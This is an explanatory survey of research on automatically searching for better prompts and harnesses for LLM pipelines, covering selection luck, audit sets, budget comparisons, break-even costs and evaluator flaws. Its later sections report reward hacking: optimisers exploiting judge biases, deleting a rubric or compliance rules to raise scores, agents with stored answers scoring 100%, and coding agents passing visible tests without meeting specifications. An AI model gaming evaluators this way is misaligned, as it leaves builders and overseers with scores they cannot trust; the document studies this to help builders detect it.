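Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that improved their own prompts for GSM8K. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it produced a very large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 separate questions. PACE made one change per run, and it was the right one. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much that five runs are too few to establish the difference.

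In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were useless or harmful. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made less than one change per run and stayed at about its starting accuracy.

These results don't contradict those of Hu and Tang, because the gains differ so much in size. A test that requires a lead of at least 20 points will easily detect a 57-point improvement and ignore noise. When Shawn made the planted instruction milder, leaving about 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained 18. Hu and Tang tried PACE only on single decisions. With 16 tasks, it gained 0.02 points per decision because it accepted almost nothing. With 128 tasks, it gained 0.43 points, compared with 0.50 for greedy acceptance.

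PACE's guarantee also covers only one candidate at a time, so over 20 useless candidates it allows one false acceptance on average. It assumes a single candidate, chosen without using the tasks it is tested on, and no longer applies if the search first picks the best of several candidates or reuses tasks from earlier rounds. PACE is a reasonable choice when a wrong change would do serious harm and the builder expects a few large gains, but a poor one for collecting many small gains.

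### Measuring the gain after the search

Even if no rule keeps luck out of the search, a builder can still measure how much the search improved the pipeline. Hu and Tang propose an audit set, a small group of tasks that the search never uses for selection. After the search, the builder compares the original and current versions on those tasks. Auditing on 64 tasks takes 128 runs, a tenth of the 1,280 that a search with 16 selection tasks uses to test its candidates.

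The table compares methods of estimating the gain. The average error shows whether a method is biased. The typical error (root mean square) shows how far a single estimate tends to be from the gain on 300 held-out tasks.

| Estimate | Average error, 16 selection tasks | Typical error, 16 selection tasks | Average error, 256 selection tasks | Typical error, 256 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
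| Gain in selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Selection score, reduced using the model | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 tasks | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 tasks | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 tasks | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

The 64-task audit removed the bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, roughly as much as the average real gain of 6.2 points in the searches with 16 selection tasks. An audit of this size can expose a false 20-point gain, but Hu and Tang estimate that a builder would need a few hundred audit tasks to tell a 3-point gain from no gain.

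Subtracting the model's estimate of luck from the selection score needs no extra runs and removes almost all of the average bias. But the correction was too large on TREC, where the gains were real, and too small on the other two tasks. In searches with 256 selection tasks, the uncorrected score had a small bias but was still closer to the truth than a 64-task audit. A small audit is therefore most useful when the selection set is also small.

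*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses reporting with a more elaborate method called SIREN. SIREN runs after the search is over, unlike PACE, which decides which changes to accept during the search. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of tasks, and splits the pool in half ten times. For each split, it uses the scores on one half to weight the candidates, then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other half. The final estimate is the average over the ten splits. SIREN also produces a confidence interval that allows for the effect of choosing among candidates.

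In tests on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models, the highest score on the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value is based on SIREN's own weighting, which barely favours the best candidates. Each weight is proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate with 70% accuracy gets only 5% more weight than one with 65%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average of the shortlist, which the best candidate should beat.

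A later analysis in the same paper supports this reading. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method's estimate with how its chosen candidate performed on fresh data, the highest score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24. Most of the apparent optimism in their main comparison therefore came from comparing different quantities. SIREN's confidence intervals may still be useful, but a builder who plans to deploy the single best candidate needs an estimate for that candidate, and an audit set gives one directly.

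### Do long searches memorise the data or chase noise?

A search that reuses its tasks for days might also gradually fit its candidates to the peculiarities of the selection set, as a student might memorise the answers to a practice exam. Better measurement helps when a search has merely picked lucky candidates, but memorisation would require new data or a shorter search.

The evidence for memorisation came from agents that write machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested several search strategies on 22 competitions and measured how often the final program would have won a medal. The agents chose that program by its validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the strategy. They called this systematic overfitting.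 The figure is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the highest test score partly reflects luck.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, later argued that noise was the main cause. In the earlier set-up, each agent split the data and reported its own validation score. Some programs therefore got an easier split than others, and some had bugs in their scoring code. One kind of bug produced a perfect score regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search. If the choice of split moves scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the luckiest of 100 equally good programs would look about 5 points better than it is.

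The AIRA2 system replaces this with "hidden consistent evaluation". Before the search begins, it randomly divides the labelled data once and uses the same division for every program.

- The agents can see 80% of the data and train their models on it.
- The central program scores every candidate on another 10%. The agents see the score but not the labels.
- The last 10% plays no part in the search and serves only to choose the final program.

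An easy split now helps every candidate equally, and a bug in an agent's scoring code can't inflate its score. However, the agents have a fifth less data to train on.

AIRA2's average percentile rank rose by about four points between 24 and 72 hours. Without hidden consistent evaluation, it fell from 56.8 to 56.3. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that hidden consistent evaluation added 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, but the averages in their results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. Choosing the final program by its test score would have added only about 4 more points.

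Programs chosen by their score on the data that guided the search kept improving on the test set as the search went on, whereas they should have got worse if the search had been memorising that data. Choosing the final program on the untouched 10% was also barely better than choosing it on the data that guided the search. Both results are evidence against memorisation as the main problem, at least over 72 hours. They also suggest that most of the benefit came from scoring every candidate in the same way outside the agents' control, and little from using separate data for the final choice.

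The comparison doesn't show how much of that benefit came from less noise, because hidden evaluation also prevents agents from exaggerating their self-reported scores. The test used one language model, three runs per competition and programs that train models on Kaggle data, so agent pipelines may behave differently. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that memorisation could become a problem as searches get more computing power.

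Hu and Tang's pre-registered study offers separate evidence that luck alone can substantially inflate the winning candidate's score. The proposer saw examples of failures from a different pool of tasks and never saw the selection tasks, so it couldn't write their answers into the instructions. With 16 tasks, the final scores were still 13 to 20 points too high. Held-out tasks can reveal this kind of error, but not an evaluator that consistently rewards the wrong thing, because then the held-out score rises too.

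## Does searching beat spending the same budget more simply?

Even if a gain holds up on new tasks, it has to be worth more than anything else the same money could have bought. For example, a search that tests 20 versions of the film pipeline on 200 questions takes 4,000 runs. If the finished pipeline will answer only 1,000 questions, the builder could skip the search and use those runs to give each question four extra attempts. If it will answer a million, those runs would provide only one extra attempt for every 250 questions, so even a small improvement from the search could make it the better use of the money.

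A fair comparison therefore gives a simpler method the same models and total budget as the searched pipeline, including the cost of the search. The simpler method might be repeated attempts or a single agent with a carefully written prompt. The experimenter should test both on unseen tasks and repeat the whole search, because a single search may succeed by luck. Readers often can't check the budgets. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and reports that none disclosed what its runs cost, though a single auditor did all the scoring.

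### More attempts or more harnesses?

Wang and colleagues compared search with simpler uses of the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the benchmark that keeps all 89 tasks but repairs 28 of them. Every method started from a bare harness with a command line as its only tool, and had a budget of five runs per task.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts at each task.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, and each one sees a summary of the attempt before.
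- Harness evolution runs every task once per round and revises one shared harness between rounds.
- Harness scaling revises the harness between attempts too, but separately for each task.

For harness evolution, they used the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had reported a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on the previous version of the benchmark. They switched off the part that looks up other people's harnesses, so any gain had to come from the search's own feedback. The table shows average results across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

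| Method | Success without the benchmark's tests | With the tests: tasks solved in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one run) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, the model picked the best of its own parallel attempts, while the other methods used their last version. Under these conditions, harness evolution did slightly worse than not searching. With the tests, five runs using successive harnesses solved fewer tasks than five runs with the original. In a single run, the best evolved harness solved 69.7% of the tasks, only about two percentage points more than the original, even though the search had used those same tasks to choose it.

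For a builder, the more important test is on new tasks, because a better harness needs only one run per task once the search is over, while parallel sampling always needs five. Wang and colleagues therefore ran harness evolution on 45 of the tasks, chose a harness using another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. Average success was 63.2% both before and after the search. The three models changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points, and the outcome of a single run changes a model's score by about 1.5 points.

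The lack of a held-out gain matters more than the size of the search, which took only about 275 runs. If the new harness had gained 4.1 points on new tasks, as parallel sampling did without the tests, it would have needed fewer total runs than parallel sampling after about 70 new tasks.

However, the test had only 34 tasks, so it could miss a real gain of several points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing the best of five harnesses. Doubling the number of rounds with Opus didn't raise held-out success, which went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

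The edits themselves were sensible. The shared harness gained rules such as producing some output early and copying fragile files before changing them. Harness scaling mostly recorded fixes specific to one task, such as which version of a program to install. A competent agent can often work these out, and the hardest tasks needed knowledge or reasoning that the edits didn't supply.

Improving a harness's results on a single attempt can even make repeated attempts less useful. Suppose one harness always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves each task 40% of the time. The first is better with one attempt, but with five attempts it still solves 50% of the tasks, while the second solves 92%. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a text-classification harness on unfamiliar datasets. The harness did slightly better than its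 baseline on two of the datasets with one attempt, but worse on all of them with 64.

### Where changing the harness wins

Wang and colleagues found the opposite on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The score for each level is (human actions / agent actions)², capped at 1.15, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets 0.25. Both methods had 2,000 actions per game and started from a strong existing harness with its memory switched off.

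Letting the agent revise its harness as it played raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Memory alone raised Opus's score to 59.3, and the rest of the gain came mainly from small programs it wrote, such as one that compares two frames. Opus wrote about 11 programs per game and ran them 132 times. The number of levels completed rose by less than 40% for both models, so the 80% rise in score also reflects quicker play and the greater weight of later levels.

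The budgets were equal only in game actions. Thinking, writing programs and running them didn't count, so the agents that revised their harnesses may have used more compute. The comparison on EdgeBench, another set of games, is stricter because both methods had 12 hours. The gains there were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

In both experiments the agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, and Wang and colleagues weren't looking for a harness that would work on other games. The results therefore support spending part of a long run on better tools, but they give little evidence about whether a search before deployment would find a good harness for new games.

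### Simpler ways to find a prompt

For prompt search, *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compared GEPA with a simpler method that has no reflection and no evolving population. In the simpler method, a fixed model writes a prompt from a few random examples. The program scores the prompt on 15 to 50 validation tasks and keeps it if it beats the best so far. With GPT-4.1 mini running the tasks, both methods averaged about 61% on six benchmarks. The simpler method used 1,761 runs per benchmark on average, compared with GEPA's 3,936, and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34.

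The two methods' averages tie, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ widely. GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA, while the simple search did better at following instructions and protecting private information. On HoVer, another benchmark that requires several searches, the simple method did badly with a small budget, so Chen reports a run that used 7,068, compared with an average of 700 on the other five benchmarks. Chen ran each method once with this model and doesn't present the result as a ranking at equal budgets. Both methods improved on the original prompts, so a builder could reasonably start with the simple search and try GEPA if the simple search stops improving.

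An optimiser can have little to add to a good hand-written prompt. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA and two newer optimisers on skills, which are written procedures that an agent reads before each task. The starting skill was a general procedure from a public repository that tells the agent to check its work completely before saying it has finished. On test tasks, agents succeeded only 0.1 points more often with the 16 optimised skills than with the starting skill. With GPT-6 Luna, the optimised skills raised success by 4 to 6 points on business workflows but lowered it by about as much on customer service.

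The apparent gains depended heavily on the starting point. Two of the optimisers gained 18 and 19 points on the business workflows when they started from three words instead of the written procedure, but this only brought them level with the searches that had started from the procedure.

The new skills also made the agent read about 16% more text, mostly because they added rules about rechecking work. Many harnesses send the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. If the fixed instructions take F tokens and each turn adds h more, a task with R turns reads

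R · F + h · R(R − 1)/2

tokens in total. With F = 5,000 and h = 1,000, going from 20 turns to 22 raises the total from 290,000 to 341,000, so 10% more turns means 18% more input. A search that scores only success won't notice this cost.

Sometimes adding one sentence to the prompt can match the gains reported for an elaborate search. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces the largest gains on twelve benchmarks this way. Those gains vanished after repairs to the evaluation, so neither the search nor the sentence had improved the agents much.

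### Would a second search find the same gain?

Rerunning only the finished pipeline can't show whether the search beat a simpler use of the same budget. *Beyond Prompts*, from Airbnb, therefore proposes reporting the held-out gain of the harness a search selects at a given budget, and how repeatable that gain is. In its experiments, some searches occasionally found large gains but still selected brittle changes.

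Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write lessons into a memory after each task. These agents learn while deployed, whereas a search runs before deployment, but both depend on early luck in a similar way. On 180 web-browsing tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three identical runs was 4.4 points without a memory and 7.8 with one. Early luck changes which lessons the agent records, and those lessons affect every later task.

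On average across the WebArena benchmark, the better of two memory methods raised the agent's success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). The usual task order also puts the easy tasks first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent with memory had a success rate 4.5 points lower than the agent without it.

A control in which nothing changes can show how much apparent gain comes from the measurement itself. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies such a control to models that train on their own answers. One common measure counts the problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts before training but solves at least once in 128 attempts afterwards. An untrained Qwen3 8B, tested twice, appeared to have learned 7 of 25 such problems, each through a single correct answer. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself,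 the rate of such false gains averaged 18%.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to their optimisers by simulating searches in which every candidate was identical to the starting skill. When at most 30 tasks were used for selection, these simulations produced apparent gains as large as those from the real searches. A builder can run a similar check by entering several copies of the original pipeline as candidates and measuring how much the best copy appears to improve.

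### Large gains from a bare start

The strongest results in favour of searching come from harnesses that lacked something important. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine models each tried to improve a minimal harness that could only run shell commands and submit an answer. Each model revised the harness using 160 validation tasks, and the final version was scored on 448 separate tasks. All nine raised the average score. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised it by 16.6 points, from 29.7 to 46.3, and the weakest raised it by 6.2. A harness built by people scored 47.5.

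| Tasks | Minimal harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's harness | Human-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

Search tasks account for about 13 of the 16.6 points, largely because the models built the web-navigation tools that the minimal harness lacked. Most developers would have supplied such tools from the start. The gain on general tasks is more impressive, since the new harness beat the human-built one.

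Huang, Yang and colleagues also dropped 397 of 2,329 candidate tasks because better harnesses had not consistently scored higher on them. This makes sense for comparing how well models build harnesses, but the same search would probably gain less on an ordinary mix of tasks. On the other hand, they scored the last harness each model wrote, although later revisions often made the harness worse. Keeping the best earlier version might have raised the gains.

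Wang and colleagues started from a similarly bare harness and found no gain on held-out tasks, but a command line is already enough for most of the solvable tasks on Terminal-Bench. *VeRO* (2026) compares a simple starting agent with a more sophisticated one. The largest gains on three benchmarks were 10.5 to 13.3 points for the simple agent and 4.5 to 6.9 for the more sophisticated one. Before running a search, a builder should therefore read some failures and add any tool that is obviously missing, then require the search to beat that improved version.

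### Does the gain survive a better model?

Builders replace their models often, so a harness that suits only one model may not stay useful for long. *StarHarness* (2026) tests whether a harness works with other models by evolving one with GPT-5.4, freezing it and giving it to them. The harness helped every model tried. The last column below shows the net share of each model's failures that the new harness removed.

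| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 75.0% | 58% |
| ITBench | GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% | 57% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 43.7% | 27% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-5.5 | 37.8% | 48.5% | 17% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.4 | 57.1% | 83.2% | 61% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 84.9% | 63% |

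The newer model always gained less in percentage points, but it had fewer failures to fix. On two of the three benchmarks, the harness removed about the same share of each model's failures. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A harness evolved with a weaker Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. It removed 69% of Qwen's failures and 59% of Gemini's.

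Transfer can also fail. In *SEAGym* (2026), a harness evolved with a GLM model raised that model's success rate by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. These figures would fit a test of 55 tasks. The 3.6-point loss would then be only two tasks, so it could be chance.

*TransHarness* (2026) runs a frozen harness on new tests and measures the failures it fixes separately from the new ones it causes. A harness from Meta-Harness gained 12.7 points from fixes but lost 16.8 from new failures, so its total fell from 73.2% to 69.0%.

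*Freehand*, a paper from December 2026, predicts that preset workflows will increasingly hinder models. According to the summary by Alfred and Bob (2026) in *The harness that decides least wins*, the paper recommends equipping models with a shell, a memory of their own and a running count of what they have used. Fixed workflows, tools and time limits help weaker models and hold back stronger ones.

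Alfred and Bob tested part of this claim with 64 runs on eight small tasks. One harness imposed a workflow and a 20-second limit on commands, and the other left both choices to the model. Both harnesses passed every run on seven of the tasks, but the freer one cost 13% to 17% less. The eighth task involved a program that took 35 seconds to build. The freer harness passed all four of its runs on that task, and the stricter one passed one of four. Alfred and Bob had designed the task to exceed the limit, so the result shows how a preset can fail, but not how often presets do. The smaller model, Haiku 5.5, also did better with more freedom, contrary to *Freehand*'s prediction. This may be because the tasks were too easy for it to need help.

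The effect of a better model probably depends on what the harness contains. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes parts that compensate for a model's weakness, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from parts that manage context or keep roles separate. The first kind tends to become unnecessary as models improve, but the second may remain useful, since a task that doesn't fit in the model's context needs some harness however capable the model is.

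Waiting for a better model can also rival searching. One of the memory methods in Ye and colleagues' study had originally raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on 684 web tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Their newer agent, built on GPT-5 mini, scored 55.3% on those tasks without any memory.

### When does a search pay for itself?

If a search makes each task cheaper without lowering quality, the number of tasks needed to recover its cost is

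break-even = cost of the search / saving per task.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a possible example. On 72 held-out planning tasks, an evolved harness raised Kimi K3's score from about 0.40 to 0.45 and cut the average number of steps from 23.3 to 10.1. If F is 5,000 tokens and h is 1,000, as before, the input falls from about 376,000 tokens per task to 96,000. At $1 per million tokens, that saves 28 cents per task, so a $500 search would pay for itself after about 1,800 tasks. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which would shrink the savings and raise the number of tasks needed.

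More often, the new pipeline is more accurate but also costs more to run. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compare the cost per correct answer. Let the original pipeline cost c₀ per question with accuracy a₀, let the new one cost c₁ with accuracy a₁, and let the search cost C. The new pipeline becomes cheaper per correct answer after

n = C / (c₀ · a₁/a₀ − c₁)

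questions. Suppose a $60 search raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and the cost per question from 2 cents to 2.2. Then n = 60 / (0.02333 − 0.022) = 45,000. If the new pipeline costs 2.4 cents, the bottom of the fraction is negative and the search never pays for itself.

El and colleagues applied this test to ADAS-style searches on four benchmarks. On two, the best designs broke even with the human ones after about 15,000 questions, but only when the meta agent ignored its own earlier designs. On the other two, they never broke even. One of those was multilingual mathematics, where the same version of the search had gained 13 points on held-out questions but produced designs that cost too much to run.

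This measure treats a wrong answer as costing no more than the run that produced it, which is reasonable only if someone can spot the error cheaply and try again. When mistakes are expensive, the builder can put a value v on each additional correct answer and use

saving per task = v · (a₁ − a₀) − (c₁ − c₀).

If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the pipeline that costs 2.4 cents saves 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 cents per question, and the $60 search pays for itself after about 1,300 questions.

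The accuracy in this formula must come from held-out tasks. If the real gain is 2 points instead of 10, the saving drops to 0.6 cents and the break-even point rises to 10,000 questions. At 100 questions a day, reaching that point takes more than three months, and the builder may well have replaced the model by then.

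## What happens when the evaluator can be satisfied without doing the task?

The accuracy figure in a break-even calculation is only as reliable as the evaluator that measured it. Suppose the judge scoring the film pipeline passes every right answer, but also any wrong answer that cites a source. Candidate A answers 70% of questions correctly and cites a source in 10% of its wrong answers, so it scores 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 73%. Candidate B answers 60% correctly but cites a source in 40% of its wrong answers, so it scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76%.

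If the two sets of results are independent, A gets the higher score about a third of the time on 20 questions, but only about 1% of the time on 2,000. The larger selection set therefore makes the search more likely to keep B, the worse pipeline. More tasks reduce random error, which is why they reduced the winner's curse. But the judge's bias toward citations is a consistent error, so B would score about 76% on held-out tasks too.

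*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks the outputs correctly. If a strict judge took five points off every candidate, the search would make the same choices. Errors that favour some candidates over others are dangerous, because the proposer can learn to produce more of whatever the evaluator wrongly rewards. For example, with the instruction "always cite a source", B would score 100% without getting any more answers right.

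### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse and colleagues formalized it in 2022. They call a score unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the real goal, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) explains. The judge that favors citations fails this test because moving from A to B raises the score and lowers the accuracy.

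Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as optimisation continues. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers for a small model's score, either by reinforcement learning or by taking the best of n samples, and checked how the large model scored the results.

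The large model's score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For the best of n samples, the large model's score followed

R(d) = d · (α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the improvement over a single sample, d measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the model normally writes, and α and β depend on the small reward model. R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the best value of n were 10, choosing from about 740 samples would be no better than taking a single one. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

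Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed, positive share of every measured gain would be real, as in Hu and Tang's model of the winner's curse. Selecting harder could then waste effort but never lower the average quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to consistent errors on answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the small model may learn to score them higher even where extra text no longer helps. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the fall.

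*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. But an imperfect score doesn't always produce this curve. In research that Wahi reviews, true quality could also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on where the score's errors lay.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

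Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking is an equilibrium whatever the training method or the design of the evaluator. Their argument rests on five assumptions and adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift their effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

1. The quality of the work has several dimensions.
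2. The evaluator measures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. When an agent has several tools, some pairs of tools interact, and each interaction adds a dimension of quality.

Let w be the importance of a dimension to the builder, r its weight in the score, and λ the degree to which the score drives the agent's behaviour, between 0 and 1. The agent then acts as if each dimension had the weight

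- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluator measures it
- (1 − λ)w if the evaluator doesn't.

The agent's weights are lowest, relative to the builder's, on the dimensions that the evaluator ignores. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into these dimensions than the builder would want, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible one.

Suppose the builder of the film pipeline cares equally about right answers and honest statements of uncertainty, but the evaluator checks only the answers. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent gives right answers a weight of 1 and honesty a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so it spends 80% on right answers and 20% on honesty. The ideal split is 50:50, but the total value is only 5% below the ideal because the first units of effort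 on honesty achieve the most. At λ = 0.9, the split becomes 99:1 and the loss grows to 23%. The proof therefore guarantees some loss, but it could be small.

Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting problems before deployment, calculated by dividing the agent's weight on a dimension by the builder's. They state that a dimension the evaluator measures will get too little effort whenever its index is below 1. The film example contradicts this. If r for right answers drops to 0.9, the index for right answers is 0.95, yet right answers still get 78% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%, because the index for honesty is only 0.5. A builder who uses the index should compare its values across dimensions.

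The fifth assumption leads to a second result, that evaluators cover a smaller share of the dimensions of quality as agents gain tools. If one in five pairs of tools interacts, 10 tools have 10 + 0.2 × 45 = 19 dimensions, and 100 tools have 100 + 0.2 × 4,950 = 1,090. With one check per tool, coverage drops from 53% to 9%. To maintain coverage, spending on evaluation would have to grow with the square of the number of tools.

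The second assumption is weakest in how it counts dimensions. Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, and conclude that it leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. But a single score that weighted every quality as the builder does would direct the agent's effort exactly as the builder wants. Wahi similarly argues that one number can be enough to rank a particular task's outputs perfectly. A check on the final outcome, such as looking for a flight reservation in the database, can also cover many tool interactions at once, because it reveals a failure whichever pair of tools caused it. What an evaluator's score leaves out or measures wrongly matters more than how many outputs the evaluator produces, and a builder has to check for these flaws in each evaluator.

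The proof also compares the agent with an ideal one, and doesn't show whether the agent got better or worse during optimisation. A search can improve every quality of a pipeline and still leave it short of the ideal. The same change also often helps several qualities. For example, a better search tool might make the film pipeline's answers more accurate and its statements of uncertainty more honest. Wang and Huang accept that such links between qualities weaken the effect, but they expect some neglect to remain unless the links are perfect.

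They report no experiments, but suggest one: give the same model more tools and see whether its work gets worse on qualities that the evaluator ignores. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start making their work harder to evaluate. The argument is a good reason to expect a search to neglect whatever its evaluator omits, but experiments are needed to show how much harm this does in practice.

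### Failures in working prompt searches

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of prompt searches in production. The searches covered ten test suites, nine for reviewing contracts and legal compliance and one for rating code quality. In most of the suites, the score that decided which prompt to keep depended at least partly on a judge.

Wahi sorts the failures into four classes and counts eleven of them, although the paper's list has twelve entries.

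| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that would run out of memory under load. A human expert gave it 1. |
| Harness and metric failures | A scoring script crashed on correct findings because the agent had returned them as a list. |
| Errors in the reference answers | A test case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. |
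| Reward hacking | Agents with access to stored answers scored 100% where the clean score was 68.1%. |

The wrong scores also misled the search. One early search was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings initially differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The model that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text with no ratings, and the program reading its output recorded a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell to 0.92, so the search selected the prompt with no rubric. Wahi reports that the problem was found only when a person checked the result.

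A constant score can beat a judge's scores on average error because average error doesn't measure whether a judge can tell good work from bad. If experts rate four projects 2, 3, 3 and 4 and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.25. Giving every project a 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it carries no information about which project is best.

The second case began with a mistake in the labels. A program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant unless it found a particular piece of text in the record. It therefore marked one agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The search then removed the false alarm by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Neither a larger test suite nor a held-out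 set would have helped if the same program had imported its labels.

Both of those searches followed someone else's mistake, but the third found the evaluator's weakness on its own. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard phrases. The search changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with those phrases. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The suites scored this way had at most 19 cases each, and no number of cases up to 19 gives both percentages. The two figures therefore probably come from different sets of cases, so the exact size of the increase means little.

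Wahi concludes that a search moves towards an evaluator's errors rather than averaging them out. The three cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Wahi collected them during other work, ran each measurement once and used one family of models. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases. Some searches also went well. On the largest suite, one round of changes fixed a net nine of the 81 training cases and two of the 19 held-out cases, and none of the safeguards had to intervene.

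### Software that passes its tests

Prompt searches can go wrong because a judge is easy to impress, and software tests also have blind spots. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far coding agents can satisfy a test suite without building what the specification requires. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a specification and two sets of tests.

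The agent can see the first set and run it as often as it likes. These tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification requires every combination in the hidden tests, and Zhao and colleagues provide a reference program for each task that passes both sets. They define the reward hacking gap as

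gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The experiments tested each of three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with three search strategies. The first refines a single program step by step and returns the last version. The second does the same but returns the version with the best visible score. The third, AIDE, searches a tree of programs. Nearly all the runs ended up passing nearly all the visible tests, so the visible score was of little use for telling working programs from poor ones.

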